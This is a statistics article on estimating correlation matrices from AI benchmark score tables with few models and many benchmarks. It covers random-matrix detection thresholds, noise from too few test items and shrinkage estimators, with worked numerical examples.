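# Covariance estimation with more benchmarks than AI models: what shrinkage methods can and cannot show

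## Score tables with more benchmarks than models

Covariance estimation means working out, from a limited sample, how a set of measurements vary together. It starts with a table that has one row per subject (a person, a tissue sample, a company) and one column per measurement, and it produces a covariance matrix, a square table with an entry for every pair of measurements. This is hard unless subjects far outnumber measurements, a problem genomics researchers faced early. Schäfer and Strimmer (2005), in *A Shrinkage Approach to Large-Scale Covariance Matrix Estimation*, describe experiments that record 1,000 to 10,000 genes in comparatively few samples. Their remedy, shrinkage, pulls the noisy matrix towards a simpler one to reduce its average error.

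AI evaluation produces the same kind of table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When two benchmarks rank the models similarly, evaluators often infer that both measure the same property, such as reasoning or social bias. The table can have more columns than rows because anyone can add a benchmark by writing more questions, while adding a model requires someone to train one.

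### A table to check by hand

A score table has one row for each of $n$ models and one column for each of $p$ benchmarks. The invented example below has $n = p = 3$ and gives scores in per cent.

| | Algebra | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Model 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mean | 60 | 60 | 50 |

Subtracting each column's mean leaves the deviations: (10, 0, −10) for algebra, (20, −10, −10) for coding and (10, −10, 0) for reading. The variance of a benchmark is the sum of its squared deviations divided by $n - 1$, so algebra has variance (100 + 0 + 100)/2 = 100, coding 300 and reading 100. For the covariance of two benchmarks, multiply their deviations model by model instead of squaring them. Algebra and coding give (200 + 0 + 100)/2 = 150, coding and reading also give 150, and algebra and reading give 50. The covariance matrix collects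 all of this, with variances on the diagonal:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 150 & 50 \\ 150 & 300 & 150 \\ 50 & 150 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing a covariance by the square roots of the two variances gives the correlation, which has no units and lies between −1 and +1. The correlation is 150/(10 × 17.3) = 0.87 for algebra and coding, 0.87 for coding and reading, and 0.5 for algebra and reading. The correlation matrix is the covariance matrix of standardised scores, which are rescaled so that every benchmark has variance one. Most analyses of benchmarks use it because benchmarks may be scored in different units, such as percentages and chess-style ratings.

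All these numbers are sample values, computed from the three models in the table. Evaluators usually want the population values, which they would compute from an unlimited number of independent models of the same kind.

A direction in benchmark space is a set of weights for combining the benchmarks into one composite score. An eigenvector of the matrix $S$ is a set of weights that $S$ only rescales. Multiplying $S$ by the weights (1, 2, 1) gives (450, 900, 450), which is 450 times the original weights, so (1, 2, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 450. The eigenvalue is the variance of the models' composite scores when the weights are scaled to length one. The weights (1, 0, −1), which contrast algebra with reading, have eigenvalue 50. The total variance is 100 + 300 + 100 = 500, so 90% of it lies along the leading direction, (1, 2, 1).

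The remaining eigenvector is (1, −1, 1). $S$ maps it to (0, 0, 0), so its eigenvalue is zero, and algebra minus coding plus reading is exactly 50 for all three models. This equation is not a law of AI capability, because any nine numbers in the table would satisfy an equation of the same form, with other weights.

### Why the eigenvalues run out

With only two models, the correlation between any two benchmarks must be +1 or −1, however unrelated the benchmarks are, unless the models tie on one of them. The mean of two scores lies halfway between them, so the two deviations from it are equal and opposite. With only models 1 and 2 above, every pair of benchmarks correlates at +1. With only models 2 and 3, algebra and reading correlate at −1, and correlations with coding are undefined because the two models tie on it and its variance is zero.

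The general argument takes a few lines. Write $z_{ij}$ for the deviation of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and look for weights $v_1, \dots, v_p$ whose composite score has no variance across the models. The weights must satisfy

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} v_j z_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for every model } i.$$

That gives $n$ equations, one for each model. But the deviations in each column add up to zero, so if the equation holds for all models except one, it holds for that one too. That leaves $n - 1$ equations in $p$ unknown weights. When $p$ is at least $n$, there are more unknowns than equations, and at least $p - n + 1$ independent sets of weights solve them. Each set is a direction with eigenvalue zero, so a table of $n$ models gives at most $n - 1$ non-zero eigenvalues, whatever the scores are.

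Estimating the means reduces the number of positive eigenvalues by one. *An Orthogonally Equivariant Estimator of the Covariance Matrix in High Dimensions* (2017) assumes that the true mean of every measurement is known, which gives $n$ positive eigenvalues, and notes that centring the data brings the number below $n$. Nobody knows a benchmark's true mean in advance, so benchmark scores have to be centred. Replacing scores with ranks doesn't help, because ranks also have a mean to subtract.

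A matrix with a zero eigenvalue is singular, meaning it has no inverse, because inverting it would require the reciprocal of zero. Several standard tools use the inverse, including regression of one benchmark on all the others and partial correlation (the correlation between two benchmarks after accounting for the rest). At $p = n$, the regression generally still has one solution, but it fits every model perfectly whatever the scores are, as the coding "law" above does, and every partial correlation is +1 or −1. Once $p$ exceeds $n$, infinitely many sets of regression weights fit the table equally well. Partial correlations are then undefined, because the other benchmarks account for every score exactly and leave no variation to correlate.

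A hypothetical panel of 20 models and 100 benchmarks holds 2,000 scores, from which an evaluator has to estimate 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 correlations. The sample correlation matrix has at most 19 non-zero eigenvalues, so at least 81 are zero. Since 100 standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 100, the non-zero eigenvalues must average at least 100/19, or about 5.3. If the benchmarks measured unrelated things, every population eigenvalue would be 1, but a table of this shape would still show a few strong directions. Schäfer and Strimmer simulated data with 100 columns and sample sizes from 1,000 down to 10, and a growing number of eigenvalues fell to zero once the sample was smaller than 100.

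### The shapes of real tables

Many published score tables have more models than benchmarks. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. It had 34 tasks to choose from, which would have made the covariance matrix singular, and dropped seven partly because it had so few models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) assembled a table of 60 models and 44 tasks. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) studied score prediction using BenchPress, a collection of scores from papers and developers' reports. BenchPress has 83 models and 49 benchmarks, but only 33.8% of its cells contain a score. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, so its table has slightly more benchmarks than models.

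The most extreme tables in both directions come from *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026), which compares score tables from 22 benchmarks and suites. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, is at one extreme, with 4,576 models and 6 benchmarks. Tables whose columns are single test items are at the other, such as SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-repair tasks and results for 134 agents (AI models set up to work through a task on their own). The factor analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) is an easier case, with 156 models and only 10 benchmarks, chosen because each had scores for more than 100 models.

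| Table | Models ($n$) | Columns ($p$) | $p/n$ | Zero eigenvalues forced by the shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard (Sha and Zhao) | 4,576 | 6 benchmarks | 0.001 | 0 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 0.06 | 0 |
| BenchPress (Smola) | 83 | 49 benchmarks, a third of cells filled | 0.59 | 0 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | 0.73 | 0 |
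| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 0.93 | 0 |
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | 56 benchmarks | 1.06 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (Sha and Zhao) | 134 | 500 items | 3.7 | 367 |
| Hypothetical panel | 20 | 100 benchmarks | 5 | 81 |
| MMLU-Pro (Sha and Zhao) | 47 | 12,257 items | 261 | 12,211 |

Whether a table has more columns than models depends partly on what the analyst counts as a column. One table in Smola's paper has 395 models and 62 benchmarks, or 0.16 columns per model. The models answered 28,659 individual questions in those benchmarks, so if each question is a column, the table has 73 columns per model.

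Estimation problems start before the number of benchmarks $p$ reaches the number of models $n$. Ledoit and Wolf (2004) point out in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* that when $p/n$ is below one but not negligible, the sample covariance matrix has an inverse, but computing it amplifies the estimation error dramatically. For example, if two benchmarks correlate at $r$, their correlation matrix has eigenvalues $1 + r$ and $1 - r$. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the reasoning test BBH and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.96, so the smaller eigenvalue is 0.04 and the largest eigenvalue of the inverse is $1/0.04 = 25$. That correlation is precise because it is based on thousands of models. With 30 models, an estimate of 0.98 would be unremarkable, and that error of 0.02 would double the largest eigenvalue of the inverse to 50.

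Missing scores further reduce the data available for estimating each covariance. If the scores in BenchPress were missing at random, two benchmarks would typically share scores for only nine or ten of the 83 models (0.338² × 83). The gaps aren't random, since developers choose what to report, but this rough estimate explains why Smola calls the table "estimation-limited" even though it has more models than benchmarks. The $n$ rows also need not be independent. For example, the 60 models in the table of Maimon and colleagues come from 24 families.

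### What the matrix is for

Analysts bring three separate questions to a score table, and a method can do well on one of them while failing another.

One question is how close the sample correlation matrix, or some improved version of it, comes to the population correlation matrix. The usual measure is squared error summed over all the entries, which Ledoit and Wolf set out to minimise. Another question is how many factors (unobserved variables that several benchmarks share) it takes to account for the correlations. We can't find this by counting non-zero eigenvalues, because the number of models limits the count. In the 20-by-100 panel, 20 models allow at most 19 non-zero eigenvalues, even if the benchmarks reflect 50 distinct abilities. The last question is which benchmarks share a property, which matters to somebody deciding whether a new test of deception duplicates an old one.

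Suppose that five of the hundred benchmarks in the panel measure deception and correlate with one another for that reason. They form 10 of the 4,950 pairs. A method that estimated the other 4,940 correlations almost correctly but shrank those ten to zero would have a very low average error, even though it had erased the group. An analyst may also correctly conclude that there are two factors but assign the wrong benchmarks to the smaller one.

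### Correlation as evidence for a shared property

Even the exact population matrix would not show why two benchmarks correlate. Psychologists treat this as a problem of construct validity, which Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains as whether a measurement accurately reflects what it is meant to measure. Two of the classic checks use correlations. Measures of the same thing should correlate strongly with each other (convergent validity) and less strongly with measures of other things (discriminant validity).

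If two benchmarks measure the same property with little error, and the models differ in that property, the two sets of scores must agree. The checks therefore test this explanation, since the scores could have disagreed. But agreement doesn't establish that the benchmarks measure the same property, because it could have other causes.

Model size is the most obvious of them. Among pupils aged six to sixteen, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Larger language models also tend to do better on most things, and Kearns argues that the capabilities factor analysis extracts from benchmark scores often turn out to be stand-ins for the number of parameters. Test format is another. Desai and colleagues found cases where benchmarks with a common design, such as the same scoring method, correlated more strongly than benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept.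 They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias, correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, so a benchmark's label is no more reliable than its correlations as a guide to what it measures.

The choice of models can even reverse the sign of the correlation between two benchmarks. Across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the mathematics benchmark MATH and the reasoning benchmark MuSR correlate at about +0.5. In a curated subset of 188 of those models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64, and they attributed the reversal to model size. Both calculations use the same benchmark questions, so it makes little sense to treat the correlation as defining a property that the tests share. It describes how the two tests relate within a particular set of models.

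Weak correlation is also ambiguous. Two accurate tests of the same skill will barely correlate if all the models are equally good at it, because their scores then vary only through noise. Desai and colleagues note that two reasoning benchmarks may give conflicting results because one of them is invalid, or because they use different but equally legitimate definitions of reasoning. Psychologists can often settle such a case by comparing a new test with one they have already validated. Few, if any, AI benchmarks have been validated this way, so researchers are usually comparing two tests of unknown quality.

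## What sampling noise does to correlations and eigenvalues

If the 100 benchmarks in the 20-model panel were unrelated, the population correlations between them would all be 0 and the population eigenvalues would all be 1, but the sample values would be very different. Random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of matrices with random entries, predicts roughly what the sample values would look like.

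### Chance correlations

If two unrelated benchmarks have normally distributed (bell-shaped) scores, their sample correlation over $n$ independent models averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.23 for 20 models. With 20 models, about one unrelated pair in twenty has a correlation beyond ±0.44, and one in forty beyond ±0.5. If all 4,950 pairs in the panel are unrelated, about 250 will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, and about 120 will have correlations beyond ±0.5.

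An evaluator is most likely to notice the most extreme pair. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, worked out how large its correlation gets. They proved that, for normal data and some other distributions, any two of the sample correlations are independent, even when they share a benchmark. It is therefore reasonable to treat the 4,950 correlations almost like separate draws. If a single pair exceeds some level with probability $q$, then the probability that no pair exceeds it is about $e^{-4950q}$. This probability is one half when $q$ is 0.00014, which for 20 models corresponds to a level of 0.75. Cai and Jiang's limiting formula for very wide tables gives the same figure.

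So half of all such panels contain a pair of unrelated benchmarks with an absolute correlation of 0.75 or more. In nine panels out of ten, the largest absolute correlation lies between 0.70 and 0.82. The median of this largest correlation falls to 0.51 with 50 models and to 0.27 with 200. With only four models, every correlation from −1 to +1 is equally likely, so half of all unrelated pairs have an absolute correlation above 0.5.

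### The eigenvalues of pure noise

Chance correlations also distort the eigenvalues, and they do so in a regular way. Write $g = p/n$ for the number of benchmarks per model. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the sample eigenvalues of unrelated measurements with variance one when $n$ and $p$ are both large. As Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, state it, the non-zero eigenvalues fill the range

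$$(1-\sqrt{g})^2 \;\le\; x \;\le\; (1+\sqrt{g})^2$$

with density

$$f(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(b-x)(x-a)}}{2\pi g x},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two ends of the range. If $g$ is above one, a further share $1 - 1/g$ of the eigenvalues equals zero. The same limits hold for correlation matrices, according to results reviewed by Morales-Jimenez, Johnstone and colleagues (2018), in *Asymptotics of eigenstructure of sample correlation matrices for high-dimensional spiked models*.

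The panel has $g = 5$, so its 19 non-zero eigenvalues range from about 1.5 to 10.5, all well above the true value of 1.

It's easier to see why if we compare models instead of benchmarks. Ledoit and Wolf (2013), in *Spectrum Estimation*, note that the $p \times p$ covariance matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as an $n \times n$ matrix built from the same data. Each diagonal entry of that smaller matrix is the sum of one model's squared deviations over the 100 benchmarks, which is about 100, divided by 20, so it is about 5. Each off-diagonal entry measures how much two models' score profiles resemble each other. For unrelated benchmarks, any resemblance is due to chance, and the entry is typically around ±0.5. If the off-diagonal entries were all zero, the non-zero eigenvalues would all be about 5. But there are 190 pairs of models, and together their small chance resemblances spread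 the eigenvalues from 1.5 to 10.5.

An analyst who didn't know this would see a leading direction that accounts for a tenth of the total variance and several others nearly as strong. An old rule for counting factors, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, would keep all nineteen.

### When a real factor stands out

Now let the benchmarks share one real factor. In the simplest version, the population matrix has one eigenvalue $L$ larger than 1, and all the others equal 1. Statisticians call this a spiked model, and the eigenvalues of 1 represent noise. Whether the factor shows up in the sample depends on whether $L$ exceeds the detection threshold:

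$$L > 1 + \sqrt{g}.$$

Above the threshold, one sample eigenvalue separates from the noise range and settles at

$$\lambda = L\left(1 + \frac{g}{L-1}\right).$$

This always exceeds $L$ by more than $g$. Below the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue is at the upper edge of the noise range, $(1+\sqrt{g})^2$, as it would be if there were no factor.

The sample eigenvector is also off. Its agreement with the true direction is usually measured by the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Above the threshold it settles at

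$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{1 - g/(L-1)^2}{1 + g/(L-1)},$$

and below the threshold it is zero. For comparison, a direction picked at random among 100 benchmarks has a squared cosine of 0.01 on average.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found the threshold for complex-valued data with at least as many samples as variables. They conjectured that real-valued data has the same threshold. Baik and Silverstein proved the threshold and the inflated eigenvalue for real data, for any ratio of variables to samples and without assuming a normal distribution. Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for a large dimensional spiked covariance model*, independently studied real normal data and showed that the eigenvectors go through a similar transition. Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013), in *Optimal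 Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*, gave all three formulas, but only for tables with no more variables than samples. For tables with more variables than samples, the sources for the squared cosine are Morales-Jimenez and colleagues, who proved it for correlation matrices at any fixed ratio, and Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*.

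Nadler also gives a derivation that needs little more than linear algebra, and it shows where the threshold comes from. Choose coordinates so that the true factor lies along the first axis and everything else is noise, with sample eigenvalues $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ spread according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. In a finite sample the factor covaries slightly with each noise direction by accident. Each of these accidental covariances raises the top eigenvalue a little, and in a large table the total effect is

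$$\lambda = L + L\,g \cdot \text{average of } \frac{\mu_j}{\lambda - \mu_j}.$$

We need a solution above the noise range. As $\lambda$ increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they can meet only if the right side is larger at the edge of the range. At the edge, the average is $1/\sqrt{g}$, so the right side is $L(1+\sqrt{g})$. The edge itself is $(1+\sqrt{g})^2$, so a solution exists exactly when $L > 1+\sqrt{g}$, and solving the equation gives the inflated eigenvalue above. If the factor is weaker, no eigenvalue separates from the noise.

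The table below applies these formulas to some of the score tables described earlier, treating the models as independent and the scores as normally distributed. The second column gives the median size of the largest correlation that unrelated benchmarks would show by chance.

| Table | Largest chance correlation | Upper edge of the noise range | Detection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard (4,576 models, 6 benchmarks) | 0.03 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
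| Burnell and colleagues (29 models, 27 tasks) | 0.55 | 3.9 | 1.96 |
| Desai and colleagues (53 models, 56 benchmarks) | 0.47 | 4.1 | 2.03 |
| Hypothetical panel (20 models, 100 benchmarks) | 0.75 | 10.5 | 3.24 |

### A small group, a general factor, and a group inside a general factor

Six benchmarks that correlate with one another at 0.5 are enough to produce a population eigenvalue above 3.24, if the panel's other 94 benchmarks are unrelated to them and to each other. The group's leading population eigenvalue is then $1 + 5 \times 0.5 = 3.5$. Morales-Jimenez and colleagues analysed this kind of arrangement, with a few correlated variables among many independent ones.

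But the factor's predicted sample eigenvalue is $3.5 \times (1 + 5/2.5) = 10.50$, barely above the noise range, which ends at 10.47. The squared cosine between the estimated direction and the factor's true direction is $(1 - 5/6.25)/(1 + 5/2.5) = 0.07$. About 93% of the squared weight in the estimated direction is therefore unrelated to the factor, and an analyst who listed the benchmarks with the largest weights would mostly be picking benchmarks that have large weights by chance. With the same 100 benchmarks, the squared cosine rises slowly as models are added, reaching 0.38 at 50 models, 0.60 at 100 and 0.90 at around 500.

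For a group of $m$ benchmarks that all correlate at $r$, the leading eigenvalue is $1 + (m-1)r$, which makes it easy to find the weakest correlation that passes in the panel:

| Benchmarks in the group | Correlation needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3 | impossible, even at 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| all 100 | 0.02 |

The five deception benchmarks imagined earlier would thus have to correlate above 0.56 to produce a separate eigenvalue. Three copies of the same benchmark would not produce one at all, even though the correlation matrix would show three pairwise correlations of exactly 1. The threshold limits only what the leading eigenvalues and eigenvectors reveal, and the data contain other information.

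It applies to a search with no candidate group in mind. An evaluator who had named the six benchmarks in advance could average the group's 15 correlations. For unrelated benchmarks that average has a standard deviation of $0.23/\sqrt{15} = 0.06$, so an average of 0.5 would be overwhelming evidence of a relationship. This works only if the evaluator chose the group before seeing the scores, because there are about 1.2 billion ways to pick six benchmarks out of 100, and the benchmarks in some of those sets will look related by chance.

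The last row of the table shows that a general factor is very different. Suppose all 100 benchmarks correlate at 0.56. The leading population eigenvalue is then $1 + 99 \times 0.56 = 56.4$, and the other 99 are all $1 - 0.56 = 0.44$. The formulas assume noise with variance 1, so we divide by 0.44, which gives $L = 128$. The squared cosine is 0.96, so twenty models are enough to recover the direction of this factor closely, even though the sample correlation matrix is singular.

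The factor's strength is much less certain. The 20 models might happen to be unusually alike in general capability, or unusually varied, which would make all 4,950 correlations too low or too high together. If the factor is normally distributed, this chance variation alone gives the average sample correlation a standard deviation of about 0.08. Adding benchmarks wouldn't reduce that, because they would all measure the same 20 models.

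Real benchmark data probably look more like a mixture of these two cases. In Epoch AI's data, typical correlations are 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 within a category. To find how large a group of related benchmarks must be before a second factor appears, we can set every correlation in the panel to 0.68, except those within one group of $m$ benchmarks, which we set to 0.79.

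By symmetry, the two eigenvectors that matter give equal weights to all benchmarks inside the group and equal weights to all those outside it. The 100 × 100 matrix therefore reduces to a 2 × 2 one. For $m = 8$ it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 + 7 \times 0.79 & 0.68\sqrt{8 \times 92} \\ 0.68\sqrt{8 \times 92} & 1 + 91 \times 0.68 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6.53 & 18.45 \\ 18.45 & 62.88 \end{pmatrix},$$

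with eigenvalues of 68.4 and 1.03. The first belongs to the general factor. The second belongs to the contrast between the group and everything else. The noise variance of the benchmarks outside the group is $1 - 0.68 = 0.32$, so $L = 1.03/0.32 = 3.21$, just short of the threshold. Nine benchmarks give 3.50.

A group therefore needs eight or nine benchmarks just to reach the threshold. At nine, the squared cosine is again 0.07, so the analyst might correctly conclude that a second factor exists but have almost no idea which benchmarks belong to it. Raising the squared cosine to one half would take a group of about 28 benchmarks, more than a quarter of the panel.

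### Below the threshold

*Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* (Onatski, Moreira and Hallin, 2013) showed that it is "overly pessimistic" to describe the threshold, as some authors have, as a fundamental limit below which nobody can reliably detect a factor from the eigenvalues. However, the paper's result isn't very encouraging either.

They considered tests that use the sample eigenvalues to decide between two hypotheses: that the data are pure noise, or that there is one factor in some unknown direction. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a factor that is really there. Above the threshold, power approaches certainty as the table grows. Below it, even the best possible test keeps a fixed chance of missing the factor, however large the table becomes, as long as $L$ and $g$ stay the same. For a test that gives false alarms 5% of the time, the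 highest achievable power is

$$1 - \Phi\left(1.645 - \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln\left(1 - \tfrac{h^2}{g}\right) + \tfrac{h^2}{g}\right]}\,\right), \qquad h = L - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Five benchmarks that correlate at 0.5 have $L = 3$. With $g = 5$, the formula gives a power of 16%. Random guessing would achieve 5%, so the test is better than chance, but an evaluator who relied on it would miss about five such groups out of six. At $L = 2$ the best power is only 6%. It rises to 100% as $L$ approaches the threshold of 3.24, but most of the increase comes after $L = 3.2$, where the power is only 30%.

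Power also depends on the test. Below the threshold, tests that check only whether the largest eigenvalue is unusually large have a limiting power of 5%, the same as their false-alarm rate. The remaining information is in small shifts across all the eigenvalues. S. John's classical test, which measures how uneven the eigenvalues are overall, uses some of this information and reaches 11% power at $L = 3$. Onatski and colleagues found that a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the eigenvalues are under each hypothesis, comes close to the best possible power.

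Even a successful test would show only that some factor exists. The squared cosine between the leading sample eigenvector and the true direction still converges to zero, so the eigenvector does not indicate which benchmarks share the factor.

### How well the formulas fit small tables

These results are all derived by letting $n$ and $p$ grow without limit while $g$ stays fixed, but they approximate moderately large tables well. Baik and Silverstein simulated 2,000 variables and 1,000 samples with population eigenvalues of 3 and 4. The predicted sample eigenvalues were 6.00 and 6.67, and the simulation with normal data gave 5.85 and 6.40. With 100 variables and 200 samples, the predictions were 3.75 and 4.67, and the simulation gave 3.55 and 4.66.

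Twenty models are far fewer than 200. In a table the size of the panel, the largest noise eigenvalue has a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 across samples, according to the limiting distribution that Onatski and colleagues quote. The group of six was expected to stand out by only 0.03, so it would pass the threshold in theory but be indistinguishable from noise in practice.

Nadler studied the threshold for finite $n$ and $p$, where the sharp cut-off is replaced by a rising probability of failure. In any particular dataset, though, the failure can be abrupt, which Nadler calls a "loss of tracking". As the noise grows, the largest noise eigenvalue overtakes the factor's eigenvalue, and the leading eigenvector switches from roughly the right direction to a random one. For a weak factor near the threshold, it seems quite possible that dropping one or two models from the panel would cause such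 a switch.

Several of the simplifications also make the worked cases look a bit better than they are. Subtracting the means uses up one model's worth of information, and replacing 20 with 19 to account for this raises the threshold from 3.24 to 3.29 and lowers the squared cosine for the group of six from 0.07 to 0.05. The noise is also unequal, since some benchmarks share much more of their variance with the general factor than others do. Under Nadler's approximation for very wide tables, the $\sqrt{g}$ term in the threshold grows by about 12% if the noise variances have a standard deviation half their mean. The worked cases also assume that the models are independent. If the 20 models carried only as much information as 15 independent ones, the threshold would be 3.58 and the group of six would fall below it.

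Morales-Jimenez and colleagues found, however, that eigenvalues of correlation matrices often vary less from sample to sample than those of covariance matrices, because standardising the scores removes some of the noise. They show this, for example, for the leading eigenvalue of normal data when all the correlations are positive. The typical eigenvalues are the same for both kinds of matrix, so the threshold doesn't change.

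### Noise from too few test items

So far we have assumed that each score is exact and that only the choice of models is random. Scores are noisy too, because a benchmark contains a limited number of questions. If a model would answer 60% of all possible questions correctly, its score on a random 100 of them has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/100}$, or 4.9 percentage points.

This noise behaves differently. Having too few models scatters correlations in both directions, so unrelated benchmarks can look strongly related. Having too few items pulls correlations towards zero, provided that the errors on the two benchmarks are independent. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the formula for this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

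$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y}.$$

$R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two benchmarks, meaning the share of the variance in each benchmark's scores that comes from real differences between models rather than from measurement error. Independent errors increase each benchmark's variance but not the covariance between them. The correlation divides the covariance by the square roots of the variances, so the errors move it toward zero.

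Suppose the models' true accuracies are centred on 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100). With 100 questions the error variance is 24, so the reliability is $100/124 = 0.81$. Two such benchmarks with a true correlation of 0.9 would have an observed correlation of about 0.73. With 25 questions each it would be 0.46, and with 1,000 questions each it would be 0.88. Reliability also depends on how much the models' true accuracies vary. If their standard deviation were only 3 points, as it might be among the current top models, 100 questions would give a reliability of $9/33 = 0.27$, and the same true correlation of 0.9 would give an observed correlation of about 0.25.

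Testing more models won't fix this, because even with thousands of them the observed correlation on 25 questions would still be 0.46. Adding questions also doesn't reduce the chance correlations that come from having only 20 models. An evaluator who knows the reliabilities can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by $\sqrt{R_x R_y}$, but this magnifies the sampling noise too. With 25 questions and 20 models, the observed correlation is 0.46 give or take 0.18, so the corrected value is 0.9 give or take 0.35, and corrected correlations above 1 would be common.

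Attenuation also depends on the errors being unrelated. If two benchmarks reuse some of the same questions, or if the same AI model grades the answers to both and favours a certain style, the errors in the two benchmarks will tend to go in the same direction and the observed correlation may be too high.

Together, the two kinds of noise make small groups harder to detect. If the six benchmarks from the earlier example have a true correlation of 0.5 and each has a reliability of 0.8, attenuation lowers the correlation between their scores to 0.4. The group's leading eigenvalue then drops from 3.5 to 3.0, which is below the threshold, and the best eigenvalue-based test would detect the group about 16% of the time.

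## Shrinkage estimators: what they change and what they leave alone

Linear shrinkage reduces sampling noise by taking a weighted average of the sample matrix and a simpler matrix, called the target, that has little or no noise. The target leaves out real structure, but with well-chosen weights the average is closer to the population matrix than the sample matrix is.

### How linear shrinkage works

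Write $S$ for the sample matrix, $\Sigma$ for the population matrix and $T$ for the target. The shrunken matrix is

$$S^* = wT + (1-w)S,$$

where $w$, between 0 and 1, is the shrinkage intensity. Ledoit and Wolf (2004) used a target with the average variance in every diagonal cell and zeros elsewhere. For a correlation matrix this is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

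They chose $w$ to minimise the expected squared error, summed over all the entries. The error of the shrunken matrix splits into two parts:

$$S^* - \Sigma = w(T - \Sigma) + (1-w)(S - \Sigma).$$

Square this and average over all the samples that might have been drawn. The cross-term disappears, because $T$ is fixed and $S$ is correct on average, which leaves

$$\text{expected squared error} = w^2 A + (1-w)^2 B.$$

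$A$ is the squared distance from the target to the population matrix, and $B$ is the expected squared error of the sample matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best intensity,

$$w = \frac{B}{A+B}.$$

At the optimal intensity $w$, the expected squared error is $(1-w)B$, where $B$ is the expected squared error of the sample matrix. Shrinkage therefore removes a share $w$ of the error, so an optimal intensity of 0.3 removes 30% of it. Any positive intensity below twice the optimum improves on the sample matrix, and any intensity above that gives a larger error than the sample matrix.

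An analyst doesn't know $A$ or $B$, but can directly measure the squared distance between the sample matrix and the target, whose expected value is $A + B$. They can estimate $B$ from the differences between models. Each model contributes its own matrix of products of deviations, and $S$ is essentially the average of these matrices, so their scatter indicates how noisy $S$ is. Ledoit and Wolf proved that, under some conditions, using the estimated intensity instead of the optimal one adds no error in the limit as $n$ and $p$ grow together. In a simulation with 40 observations of 20 variables, shrinkage removed 49.3% of the error, close to the 50% predicted by the theory. They found the theory a good approximation from about 20 observations and 20 variables upwards.

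### An intensity for correlations

Schäfer and Strimmer applied the same argument to correlations, with the identity as the target. Their estimated intensity is

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(r_{ij})}{\sum_{i \ne j} r_{ij}^2},$$

cut off at 1 if it comes out higher. The numerator estimates the sampling noise in the correlations, and the denominator is their squared distance from zero. If the correlations are no larger than noise alone would make them, the ratio is close to 1.

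The three-model table from the start can serve as an example, although nobody should trust an intensity estimated from three models. To estimate the variance of one correlation, standardise both columns and multiply them model by model. For algebra and coding the products are 1.15, 0 and 0.58, and their squared deviations from their mean add up to 0.67. Schäfer and Strimmer multiply this sum by $n/(n-1)^3$, here 3/8, which gives 0.25. The other two pairs also happen to give 0.25. The squared correlations are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, so

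$$\hat w = \frac{0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25}{0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25} = 0.43.$$

Shrinkage therefore lowers the two correlations of 0.87 to 0.49 and the correlation of 0.5 to 0.29.

Schäfer and Strimmer tested the method on 200 simulated gene networks, each with $p = 100$ genes and 198 true links (4% of the possible pairs), using between $n = 10$ and $n = 200$ samples. They used the shrunken matrix to estimate partial correlations, which require an inverse. At every sample size, its squared error was lower than that of two older estimators, one of which used the pseudoinverse in place of the missing inverse. About 90% of the links the method reported were real, but below 30 samples it had no power to detect any. Schäfer and Strimmer attributed this to the simulation, which produced mostly weak links. The result still shows that a method can lower the average error without detecting the network's structure.

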